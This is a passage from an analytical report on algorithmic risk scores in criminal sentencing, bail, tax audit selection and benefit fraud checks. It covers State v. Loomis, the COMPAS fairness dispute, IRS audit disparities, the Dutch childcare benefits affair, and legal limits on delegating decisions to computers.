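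Risk scores have some predictive value. In a validation study of New York probationers, DCJS, the state's criminal justice agency, found rearrest rates of 16.9% in the low band, 32.7% in the medium band and 53.8% in the high band. Police rearrested high-risk people about three times as often as low-risk people, but nearly half of the high-risk group had no new arrest. The usual summary measure is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. It was 0.71 in the New York study, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. That is useful for allocating probation officers' time, but it is weak grounds for locking up a particular person.

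### State v. Loomis

In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court had to decide whether a sentencing judge could consider a COMPAS risk score. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The presentence report included COMPAS charts that rated him high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how harsh a sentence should be. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

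Loomis raised three objections to the use of his COMPAS score. He argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the score because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. He also argued that he had a right to an individual sentence, whereas COMPAS describes groups. His third objection was that the software took his sex into account. A psychologist who testified for him pointed out that the court did not know whether COMPAS compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

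Justice Bradley (2016), writing for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, rejected all three of Loomis's objections to the risk score. The court reasoned that Loomis could challenge the score's accuracy because he had seen the same report as the judge and could correct the answers it listed, such as 12 previous arrests. It found that the score was compatible with individual treatment because it was one piece of information among several and helped the judge consider him as a whole person. It also accepted the tool's use of sex because men reoffend more often than women, so ignoring the difference would misclassify both, and Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

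The first answer is the weakest. Loomis could show that he had 11 arrests, not 12, but he could not find out whether the extra arrest had affected his score or argue that the formula gave arrests too much weight.

The court set three limits on the score's use. A judge may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Within those limits, a judge may use the score to help divert low-risk people from prison or set conditions of probation.

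Every report with a COMPAS score must now also carry written warnings that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than high-risk individuals, that some studies have raised the question of whether the tool disproportionately rates minorities as high risk, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers designed it for the prison service, not for sentencing. These are good reasons for caution, but a judge who reads them still does not know how much to discount a score, for example whether to treat an 8 as a 7 or ignore it.

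Bradley upheld the sentence largely because the trial judge had later said that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS, and concluded that the score had received "little or no weight". This reasoning is uncomfortable because the judge had cited the risk assessment at sentencing as a reason for refusing probation, and few judges asked afterwards would say that an improper factor had decided the sentence. The ruling also allows risk scores because they can help judges, yet it found this use lawful because the score had made little or no difference. Chief Justice Roggensack, who agreed with the result, tried to resolve this by saying that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. Nobody but the judge can check that distinction. Justice Abrahamson, also concurring, pointed out more bluntly that the court had asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, and had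 refused to accept a brief from Northpointe.

### The ProPublica dispute

Two months before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica had reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Its reporters obtained the scores of people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with court records to see who had a new arrest within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%) had received such a score. The opposite mistake was more common for white defendants. Among those who reoffended, 48% of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

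Northpointe replied that the right test was whether defendants with the same score were rearrested at similar rates regardless of race. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were later arrested again. A judge could therefore read a "high" score in roughly the same way for either group, and if anything the label was slightly harsher on white defendants.

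ProPublica and Northpointe both calculated their figures correctly from the same counts. ProPublica measured how often people who were not rearrested had received a high-risk score, while Northpointe measured how often people with a high-risk score were not rearrested. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that when two groups have different rearrest rates, a score that equalizes Northpointe's measure across the groups cannot also equalize both the false positive and false negative rates.

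The proof needs only a few definitions. The base rate, p, is the share of a group whom police arrest again. The miss rate, FNR, is the share of those people whom the score labels low risk. Precision, PPV, is the share of flagged people whom police arrest again. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR). For every person it flags correctly, it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly, so with a precision of 0.6 there are two wrong flags for every three right ones. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of false positives. Dividing by the N × (1 − p) people with no new arrest gives the false positive rate:

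FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a precision of 0.6 and a miss rate of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people that differ only in their base rates.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 500 | 300 |
| New arrest, correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| No new arrest, wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| No new arrest, total | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

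A law-abiding member of the first group is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk score as one in the second, although the score is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same precision and miss rate for white defendants as it had for Black defendants, the formula would give a white false positive rate of about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. So most of the gap ProPublica found follows from the difference in base rates. Moving the cut-off does not remove the gap, and Chouldechova found substantial imbalance even when only scores above 7 counted as high.

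The base rates are doubtful, partly because they measure arrests rather than crimes. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a mistake in the two-year data. ProPublica dropped non-reoffenders whom it could not follow for two full years but kept reoffenders with equally short follow-up, so the rearrest rates and precision figures are too high. The false positive rates are unaffected because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. Correcting the mistake changes some of the figures but does not resolve the conflict.

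### Who chose the fairness measure

Judges benefit from equal precision because a label then means the same thing for defendants of any race. Defendants who would not go on to offend can reasonably want equal false positive rates, so that their chance of being wrongly labelled does not depend on their race. A county could equalise the false positive rates by using a higher cut-off for Black defendants, but some people with the same score would then get different labels because of race, which American courts would be very unlikely to allow. Raising the cut-off for everyone would reduce wrongful labels in both groups, but it would also lead to the release of more people who go on to offend, and some of their victims would live in the same neighbourhoods as the defendants.

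Statistics can describe these trade-offs but cannot rank them. Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice affects who bears the risk of unnecessary jail and who bears the risk of crime, and in other areas of criminal justice a legislature would normally have to make such a choice openly. The harm from a false positive also depends on how courts respond to a high score. A mistaken score wastes a little money if it leads to a text-message reminder and a lift to court, but the person may lose their job if it leads to bail they cannot pay.

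No public body in Broward County appears to have chosen which measure of fairness the risk scores should meet. Northpointe built a tool to predict reoffending, and the sheriff's office used it. Tools of that kind tend to have similar precision across groups. The public argument began only after ProPublica had requested the records.

With the PSA, it is easier to see who made which choices. APPR's *PSA Core Requirements* (2022) forbids courts to alter the nine factors, their points or the conversion to scaled scores, so a private foundation's researchers decided how much being 22 should count against someone. Each jurisdiction draws up its own list of violent offences and a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores with recommended conditions. People can at least ask local officials about the conditions the matrix recommends for a score of 4. Fixing the weights has a good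 technical justification, since a county that changed them would no longer be using the tool the researchers tested, but it leaves the county's elected officials with no say over them.

### What judges do with scores

The most optimistic evidence comes from a simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York City bail cases to predict which defendants would fail to return to court. They estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to detain. They could not observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so they relied on cases being assigned to lenient and strict judges more or less by chance. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would detain, and the behaviour of those defendants indicates what would have happened if strict judges had released similar people. *Algorithmic Risk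 Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports the result as a fall in crime of up to 24% with no increase in the jail population. In the main analysis, "crime" meant missed court dates, because New York law required bail judges to consider only the risk of flight.

Real courts give judges a risk score but leave the decision to them, whereas the simulation replaced them. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, which added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The guidelines recommended diverting nonviolent offenders from prison or jail if they scored below a cut-off, and raised the top of the recommended sentencing range for sex offenders who scored above one.

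Defendants who score just below and just above a cut-off are almost alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably the effect of the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer. The recommendations clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for diversion received it.

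Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, but low-risk people served less time and high-risk people served more. This shift should have reduced crime if the scores had improved judges' choices, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), the published version of the study, also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

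Age explains much of why judges depart from risk scores. Young people reoffend more, so they get high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because a 19-year-old is less to blame. Introducing the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. If judges had fully followed the scores, the increase would have been 15 points, and young defendants' sentences would have lengthened by 53% relative to those of older defendants. Judges who departed from the score were often pursuing a different aim, so not every departure should count as a prediction error. The same objection applies to the New York simulation, but less strongly, because bail decisions are supposed to depend on risk, not blame.

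Judges' freedom to depart from the scores protected young defendants, but in some courts it also favoured white defendants. Statewide, there was no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities, though a moderate increase in relative sentence lengths for Black defendants remains possible. Disparities did grow in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more willing to overlook a high score when the defendant was white.

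Sentences for sex offenders fell overall, although the reform could only authorise longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have given judges political cover for leniency, which would mean that the score affected sentences partly by changing who could be blamed for them. Judges told the researchers that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than detaining someone who would not have reoffended.

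The results were similar for bail in Kentucky. A 2011 law required judges there to consider a risk assessment, and releases without money bail rose sharply, then gradually fell back as judges returned to their old habits. In a policy brief on the two states, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects of these tools "depend crucially on how judges use them".

The cleanest test is a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) by Kosuke Imai and colleagues. Over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, the judge at a first hearing saw the PSA scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases and decided the others without them. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a written promise to return. Early results showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants'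 later behavior.

A follow-up, *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2024), tested whether the PSA made decisions more accurate, meaning that cash bail went to people who would otherwise have missed court or faced a new arrest. It found no improvement. Without the PSA, judges chose a signature bond in about 75% of cases, including 21% in which the hidden recommendation was cash bail. The PSA's recommendations on their own generally did worse than the judge's decisions because they called for cash bail too often. These findings seem to conflict with the New York simulation, but the two studies tested different things. Kleinberg's team built a complex model for one city and held the number of detentions fixed, while Dane County used a nine-item checklist and local rules that turned scores into recommendations. Stricter or looser rules would have given a different result with the same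 scores.

The trial may also have understated the effect of a permanent system. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data in simulations and showed that an experiment's design can change the measured effect on judges. For example, a judge who sees scores on Monday may start to weigh pending charges as the PSA does, and keep doing so on Tuesday in cases without scores. Decisions in the two sets of cases would then look alike even though the PSA had affected both.

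### Where the law requires, limits or rejects scores

By 2016, according to Bradley, Kentucky required sentencing judges to consider risk assessments, Ohio had ordered its corrections department to choose a single tool for sentencing and other uses, and Arizona required reports on anyone eligible for probation to include the results. Indiana's Supreme Court encouraged the use of scores but said they should not set the length of a sentence. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) includes an August 2023 list of states with some form of risk assessment at sentencing, among them Alabama, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon, Hawaii and Illinois, as well as Colorado, which has it for sex offenders.

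Bail has been more contentious. In 2020, California voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with risk assessment statewide. That year the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted these tools for years, withdrew its support over their effect on racial inequality. Illinois abolished cash bail in 2023 and allows courts to use risk tools, but not as the sole basis for refusing release. Since 2019, Idaho has required developers of pretrial tools to open their records to the public. Most of these laws allow risk scores but restrict how courts use them, much as *Loomis* did. Such restrictions depend on judges knowing, and honestly reporting, what influenced them.

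### A score the judge may ignore

A risk score doesn't change anyone's legal rights, and a judge can usually disregard it without breaking the law. On a narrow view, the judge therefore exercises all the public power, and the score is evidence, much like a probation officer's opinion. Witnesses' opinions often influence judges, but witnesses aren't treated as office-holders for that reason.

The comparison with a witness fails at Virginia's cut-offs. Two nonviolent offenders one point apart on either side of a cut-off were practically the same, but one was more likely to be locked up. This was because of where the cut-off had been set, which was a policy decision, rather than the judge's opinion of them. State legislators had wanted to divert about a quarter of the lowest-risk drug and property offenders bound for prison, and the sentencing commission designed the tool with that aim. A cut-off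 pushes every case in the state in the same direction, even if no judge has automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output unchecked. A defendant's lawyer can question a probation officer whose opinion affects that one case, but the people who chose the cut-off do not come to the hearing.

A score that judges may ignore can still be an exercise of public power, and that power lies with whoever chose the outcome, the weights and the cut-offs. Canada's rules on automated decisions therefore cover systems that only give an officer a score. In Virginia the power rested with a public commission that lawmakers could summon and overrule. Much of the power rests with a foundation in the case of the PSA, and in the case of COMPAS with a company that kept its formula secret from the court reviewing it. The judge cannot answer for weights that someone else set, and the people who set them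 can say they only gave advice. If a defendant with a low score is released and kills someone, the judge can point to the score, and APPR can point to its statement that the PSA "does not replace judicial discretion".

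## Systems that choose whom to investigate: tax audits and benefit fraud checks

Tax and benefit agencies also score people, but they use the scores to choose whom to investigate, because they cannot check everybody. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, audited about one in 190 individual tax returns for 2014. Unlike a defendant with a high risk score, who gets a hearing before a judge, a person selected for investigation usually finds out from a letter asking for documents. An investigation can do harm before anyone rules on the case, and in some programmes people lose money without a member of staff first examining their case. Officials nevertheless often say that selection decides nothing, on the grounds that staff examine each case before anyone loses money.

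### How the IRS selects returns

The IRS picks a small share of its audits at random, and between 2010 and 2014 it examined roughly 14,000 such returns a year almost line by line. These research audits are expensive and intrusive, but they show how much tax people underreport, including people nobody suspected. The developers of the PSA, the bail tool, had no equivalent evidence about defendants whom judges had detained.

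The agency keeps the details of its other selection methods confidential, but *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) outlines them. Some programmes score returns for total likely underreporting, and examiners then read the high-scoring returns and pick the issues to pursue. Others look for one kind of error.

The most important of the narrower programmes deals with the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports working people on low and middle incomes. If the credit is larger than the tax a person owes, the IRS pays out the difference. In 2014 it was worth up to $6,143 for someone with three or more children. Each child generally had to have lived with the claimant for more than half the year. A system called the Dependent Database checks returns against birth, custody and prison records and applies rules and risk scores. It selected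 about three-quarters of the EITC returns audited for 2014, and no examiner reviewed its choices.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined this program. According to FedScoop's *IRS's AI system to flag returns for audit may include unintended bias*, a machine-learning model ranks the returns that the database flags, and the IRS works down the list until it reaches its planned number of audits. Whether a return is audited therefore depends on the agency's capacity as well as on how suspicious the return looks.

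Newer systems usually leave the decision to open an audit to an official. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 43 AI projects for tax compliance and fraud detection in June 2025, 18 of them in operation. Most give an official a risk score or a recommendation to use in that decision.

### Measuring a racial gap without records of race

Tax returns do not record race, so Elzayn and colleagues estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their first name, surname and neighbourhood. About 12% of Americans are Black, which gives starting odds of 12 to 88. Suppose someone's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, their surname is twice as common, and Black people are four times as likely as others to live in their neighbourhood. Multiplying the odds by 3 × 2 × 4 gives a probability of about 77%. This assumes the three clues are independent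 once race is known, which is not quite true, so the researchers checked the estimates against about 2.5 million North Carolina voter records, most of which stated the voter's race, and found them reasonably accurate.

They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method counts a taxpayer with a 77% probability of being Black as 77% of a Black taxpayer and 23% of a non-Black one. This partly mixes the two groups, so it tends to understate the gap. The second method fits a straight line to audit rates as the probability rises from 0 to 1. It overstates the gap if the names and neighbourhoods typical of Black taxpayers are also associated with something else that attracts audits, such as low income.

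In symbols, let Y be 1 if the IRS audits the return, B be 1 if the taxpayer is Black, b be the estimated probability and D be the true gap. With enough data, the two methods give:

First estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

Second estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The first covariance is positive if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability of being Black. The second is positive if, within each race, people with a higher estimated probability of being Black face more audits. Both were positive in the North Carolina data, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

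The study covered about 148 million returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. By the first estimate, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. The second estimate put the gap at 1.34 points. By these estimates, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Results were similar for other years from 2010 to 2018.

Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more heavily, but in the main analysis this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Most of the gap arose among EITC claimants, where Black claimants were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited as other claimants. Prejudice among examiners is unlikely to be the cause, because software that had no information about race selected most of these returns.

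### What the software was looking for

The researchers used the random audits, which show what was wrong with each return, to simulate other ways of choosing which EITC claimants to audit. Each simulation kept the number of audits the same and changed only the rule for ranking returns. The table gives the resulting audit rates, calculated using the first of the two methods.

| Returns selected | Black claimants | Other claimants |
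|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The gap reverses when the target changes from overclaimed credits to all unpaid tax. Suppose a building contractor hides most of his income and so owes $20,000 more than he reported, including $3,000 for a credit he should not have received. Another man improperly receives $5,000 in credits by claiming two nephews who lived with him for only five months of the year. A program that looks for overclaimed credits puts the uncle first, and changing its target to all unpaid tax moves the contractor ahead of him.

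Mistakes about children are more common among Black claimants. In the random audits, auditors disallowed at least one child or other dependent for about 27% of Black claimants, compared with 16% of other claimants. A likely reason is that an unmarried person generally can't claim a partner's child, even if they help support the child, and Black Americans marry less often. The claimants who hide the most business income are disproportionately not Black.

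Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who do not qualify for refundable credits, and the simulation with that target closely resembles what the IRS did. The target explains only part of the gap, because the real gap is larger than the one produced by selecting the largest actual overclaims. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that custody and family records may predict errors less well for Black claimants.

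The IRS had reasons for its choice. About a quarter of EITC money is paid in error, and Congress has pressed for enforcement since a 1997 deal that protected the credit's funding. Checking a child's address by post is also cheap, and an audit of an EITC return costs about $23 on average, compared with about $370 if the return includes substantial business income. But in the simulations, the returns with the largest predicted underreporting yielded an average of $10,164 in unpaid tax, compared with $5,952 for those with the largest predicted overclaims. The difference of about $4,200 far exceeds the extra cost of the audit, although the IRS would need more trained examiners and would not collect everything it found.

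The IRS confirmed the disparity in 2023. Its commissioner at the time, Danny Werfel, told Congress that the agency would substantially reduce postal audits of refundable credits and was changing how it selected EITC returns. Halving audits without changing the selection would reduce the audit rate from 3.00% to 1.50% for Black claimants and from 1.04% to 0.52% for others. Fewer people would be audited, but Black claimants would still be almost three times as likely to be audited as others. To change that ratio, the IRS has to change what the software looks for or how it predicts it.

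GAO's earlier review had also found no evidence that the IRS had comprehensively examined the database's rules and filters. Some of the database's risk scores differed by sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. For two decades, these scores had influenced who was audited. The IRS accepted all six of GAO's recommendations.

### More AI and fewer specialists

GAO reported in March 2026 that the IRS had 126 active AI projects in June 2025, compared with 10 on its first public list in August 2022. This comparison overstates the growth, because 43 projects had begun before the first list but the IRS did not add them to its inventory until 2023 or later. About two-thirds of the 126 began after June 2022, which suggests that the number roughly tripled. Most of the 126 were still in development.

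The inventory also left out several AI tools that contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases, and over a quarter of its entries listed no expected benefit. Another 65 projects were on the internal list but exempt from publication as sensitive or as research. There may be good reasons to hide a fraud detector from the public, but leaving a tool off the internal list also hides it from the agency's own supervisors.

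Meanwhile, the IRS had lost many of the people who understood these systems, including 63 research division employees who worked on AI at least part of the time and more than three-quarters of the team responsible for AI governance. Officials told GAO that cuts to enforcement would also damage future models, because fewer audits would produce fewer results to train them on. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) had already urged the agency to make better use of such results.

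TIGTA examined the safeguards again in September 2026. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reported that four of the five cases TIGTA reviewed had no documents describing how staff had tested the data. Managers said they had done the checks but had not made it a priority to write them down. They may well have done so, but an inspector or a court would have to take their word for it. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the agency had not assessed the risks of some uses at all. The IRS promised impact assessments for the high-impact systems already in use, with a target date of November 2026.

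Within days of that report, the agency's head was promoting an "AI-first IRS". Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, noted that the agency had hired more than 4,000 people during the year, but its headcount had barely changed after it cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. AI could help a smaller agency direct its audits better, and the simulations suggest they could be directed much better. But changing what a selection model targets requires people who know how the model works, and the IRS has lost many of them.

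### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021 over the childcare benefits affair, which shows how much harm can follow when a flag leads to harsh enforcement. The tax authority paid parents in advance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it scored new applications and changes to existing ones with a risk classification model, trained on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Staff then examined the highest-scoring cases.

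Being a foreign national or having a low income raised a person's score. The authority defended its attention to low incomes by saying that poorer parents received larger benefits, so mistakes cost more. Until 2018, the model also used a yes-or-no indicator of whether the applicant was Dutch. Foreign nationals needed lawful residence to qualify, but the authority could have checked that directly. In 2020, the Dutch data protection regulator concluded that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that investigators had used nationality outside the model, for example by searching for Ghanaian applicants after reports of fraud involving some Ghanaians.

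According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the official who received a flagged case was not told why the model had scored it highly, and so did not know what to check. Parents had to supply evidence of their childcare costs and arrangements, and the authority often stopped their payments in the meantime. If something was missing, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. Under the interpretation that Dutch courts accepted until 2019, a family that received €12,000 could owe all of it if it could not prove that it had paid €500 of its own share of the costs.

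The model did not cause all of this. Many of the best-known cases began when staff investigated everyone who used a particular childminding agency, and the demands for full repayment came from how officials and judges read the law. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but families with small errors in their paperwork would still have faced ruin.

### Choosing Universal Credit claims for review

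In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model that identifies Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (2026). The department says staff will make all the decisions. The model feeds into Targeted Case Reviews, which check whether people are receiving the correct amount, according to Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review*. A review can reveal an underpayment as well as an overpayment or fraud.

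Four weeks before that report, the department had given Parliament a rather different impression. The Conservative MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals proved justified, and how the results differed by protected characteristics such as race and disability. In its reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures, and it listed Targeted Case Reviews among its measures against fraud and error without mentioning a model.

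The word "directly" matters because a model can pick a claim for review and the reviewer can then refer it to fraud investigators. In that case the model has made no direct referral, although the investigators might never have noticed the claimant without it. The answer can therefore be accurate even if an MP learns very little from it about how the department uses AI to choose whom it checks.

Those missing figures matter because of the department's record with an earlier model, which looked for fraud in requests for advances (loans against a first Universal Credit payment). Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* reports that the model discriminated against older people, disabled people and people of certain nationalities. In a letter to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in December 2025, DWP said the model had identified about 7,000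 high-risk requests that staff went on to reject, directly saving less than £5 million over three years, or at most about £700 a request. To judge whether the model was worth using, one would also need to know how many legitimate requests it flagged and how long those applicants waited for their money.

### Whether selection decides anything

The argument that selection decides nothing has some force, because an official who opens a file has not yet made a binding decision. Good selection also spares honest people from investigation. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 benefit claims are wrong, and a model picks 10,000 for review, including 2,500 of the wrong ones. Staff would then review 7,500 correct claims. If they chose claims at random, they would need to review about 50,000 to find as many errors, and 47,500 of those claims would be correct. An agency that refused to use predictions would either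 miss more errors or investigate far more innocent people.

But in many EITC audits, the IRS can deny the credit without anyone finding that the claim was false. In 2014 it conducted 94% of EITC audits by post, and about two-thirds took place before it had paid the refund. The agency holds back the refund until the audit ends, and if the taxpayer does not reply, it generally disallows the credit. Someone who has moved house or does not understand the letter can lose the money because software selected the return and no answer arrived, much as in Michigan's fraud cases.

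Withholding a payment also affects the person immediately, even if an official later rules in their favour. The average EITC claim in 2014 was $2,122, a large sum for a low-paid worker to wait for. If an agency automatically freezes payments to everyone a system selects, the freeze is very close to a binding decision. In the UK, Public Law Project's *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns* describes an earlier DWP pilot that flagged payments as potentially fraudulent and stopped them before they went out.

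An investigation can harm people even when it doesn't freeze their payments. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports that the department repeatedly reviewed a woman's claim although it knew of her history of suicidal thoughts. This is one person's account, and nothing suggests that the new model selected her. Elzayn and colleagues also cite evidence that audits discourage people from claiming tax credits they qualify for.

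Selection also determines who escapes scrutiny. In the example of the two tax returns, no official can later correct the decision to pass over the contractor, because no official ever sees his file. An examiner who handles the uncle's return fairly still works within a policy of pursuing mistakes about children ahead of hidden income. Whoever sets that policy exercises public authority, as did whoever chose the cut-offs for Virginia's risk scores, whether or not each resulting selection is a binding decision.

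### Secrecy and the missing appeal

An American taxpayer can challenge the result of an audit within the IRS or in federal court, but has no ordinary appeal against being selected for one. Someone whose return was correct has no adverse result to challenge, and usually no way to be compensated for the time and worry. In Britain, the DWP tells people when it has made an automated decision about them and how to ask for a human review, according to a ministerial answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2025). If staff make all the decisions in a Targeted Case Review, as the department says, being selected for one would apparently not give someone the right to ask for that human review.

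A full right of appeal against selection would be hard to operate. If the IRS had to show every taxpayer which entries had raised their score, people who wanted to cheat would learn which entries to change. They could also use appeals to delay audits. Some secrecy is therefore justified. The researchers who worked with the IRS had to leave out details that might help people avoid selection.

Their study also shows how much an agency can reveal safely. It disclosed that the IRS was pursuing overclaimed credits, how audit rates differed by race and what a different target would have produced, without publishing the scoring formula. A tax evader gains little from knowing the audit rate for Black claimants. The need for secrecy also doesn't justify keeping the reason for a flag from the official handling the case, as the Dutch authority did. The DWP could publish how often its reviews find errors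 in different groups' claims without disclosing what makes the model select a claim. Spencer asked for similar figures in October.

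## Whether the law can hand an official's discretion to a machine

Whoever sets the cut-off in a risk score exercises public power, and a court may ask who gave them that power. Legislation usually gives a power to a named office-holder, such as a minister or a tax commissioner. Lawyers have long held that the holder may not pass it on without authority, a rule known as *delegatus non potest delegare* (a delegate may not delegate). If Parliament lets a licensing officer decide who may run a bar, the officer can't leave the choice to a friend, even a sensible one, because Parliament chose the officer. By the same reasoning, the officer can't leave the choice to a program unless some law allows it.

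### Why civil servants may act for a minister

If the rule against delegation were applied literally, government would come to a halt, since one British minister would have to decide millions of benefit claims. The Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). During the war, an official had requisitioned a food factory under a power that in practice belonged to the minister of works. The owners objected that the minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene replied that no minister could personally attend to everything done in a department's name, and that constitutionally the official's decision was the minister's own. On this view, the minister has not delegated any power to the official.

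Legislation can displace the Carltona principle. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s. The law had required the Secretary of State to consider the detention order personally, but a junior minister had made it.

Greene thought the Carltona principle tolerable because ministers answer to Parliament for their officials, and would have to answer for giving important work to someone too junior. A minister can answer for a program just as well, but the principle also depends on someone in the department considering the case in the minister's place. If nobody does, there is no official's decision to treat as the minister's, so Carltona does not clearly extend to software. Britain's benefits legislation expressly mentions decisions by computer, which suggests that its drafters did not want to rely on Carltona alone.

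### A letter without a decision

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian court had to determine whether a computer-generated letter contained a decision. Pintarich owed income tax and interest. In December 2014 the tax office sent him a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it said included interest. Pintarich paid, and the office later demanded more interest. The officer on the case had produced the letter by typing details into a template system, and had not seen the letter before it went out. The office said nobody had decided to give up the interest.

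The Full Federal Court ruled two to one for the tax office. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had gone through the mental process. Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought the legal idea of a decision had to change as technology changed how agencies decide. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if an agency could announce a decision in an official letter and later disown it because of what had or hadn't happened in an officer's mind. The High Court refused permission to appeal.

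The majority's test makes some sense, since a misprint should not cancel a tax debt, but it has strange results when a system makes the decisions. If a program refuses a claim and no official looks at the file, nobody has made a decision under this test, so the claimant may have nothing to appeal against and the agency has not done its duty to decide. The test also favours the agency, because only its staff know whether anyone thought about the case, and they have a reason to say nobody did when the agency wants to withdraw an output that favours the citizen.

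### Statutes that treat the output as the official's act

Parliament can legislate that a computer's output counts as the official's decision. Section 495A of Australia's Migration Act, added in 2001, lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make decisions under designated parts of migration law. The programs must be under the minister's control, and the law treats the minister as having made the decisions. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to a Senate committee from the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, reports that Australian Acts contained 46 provisions for decisions by computer by 2024. Governments had added them piecemeal, many without any safeguards.

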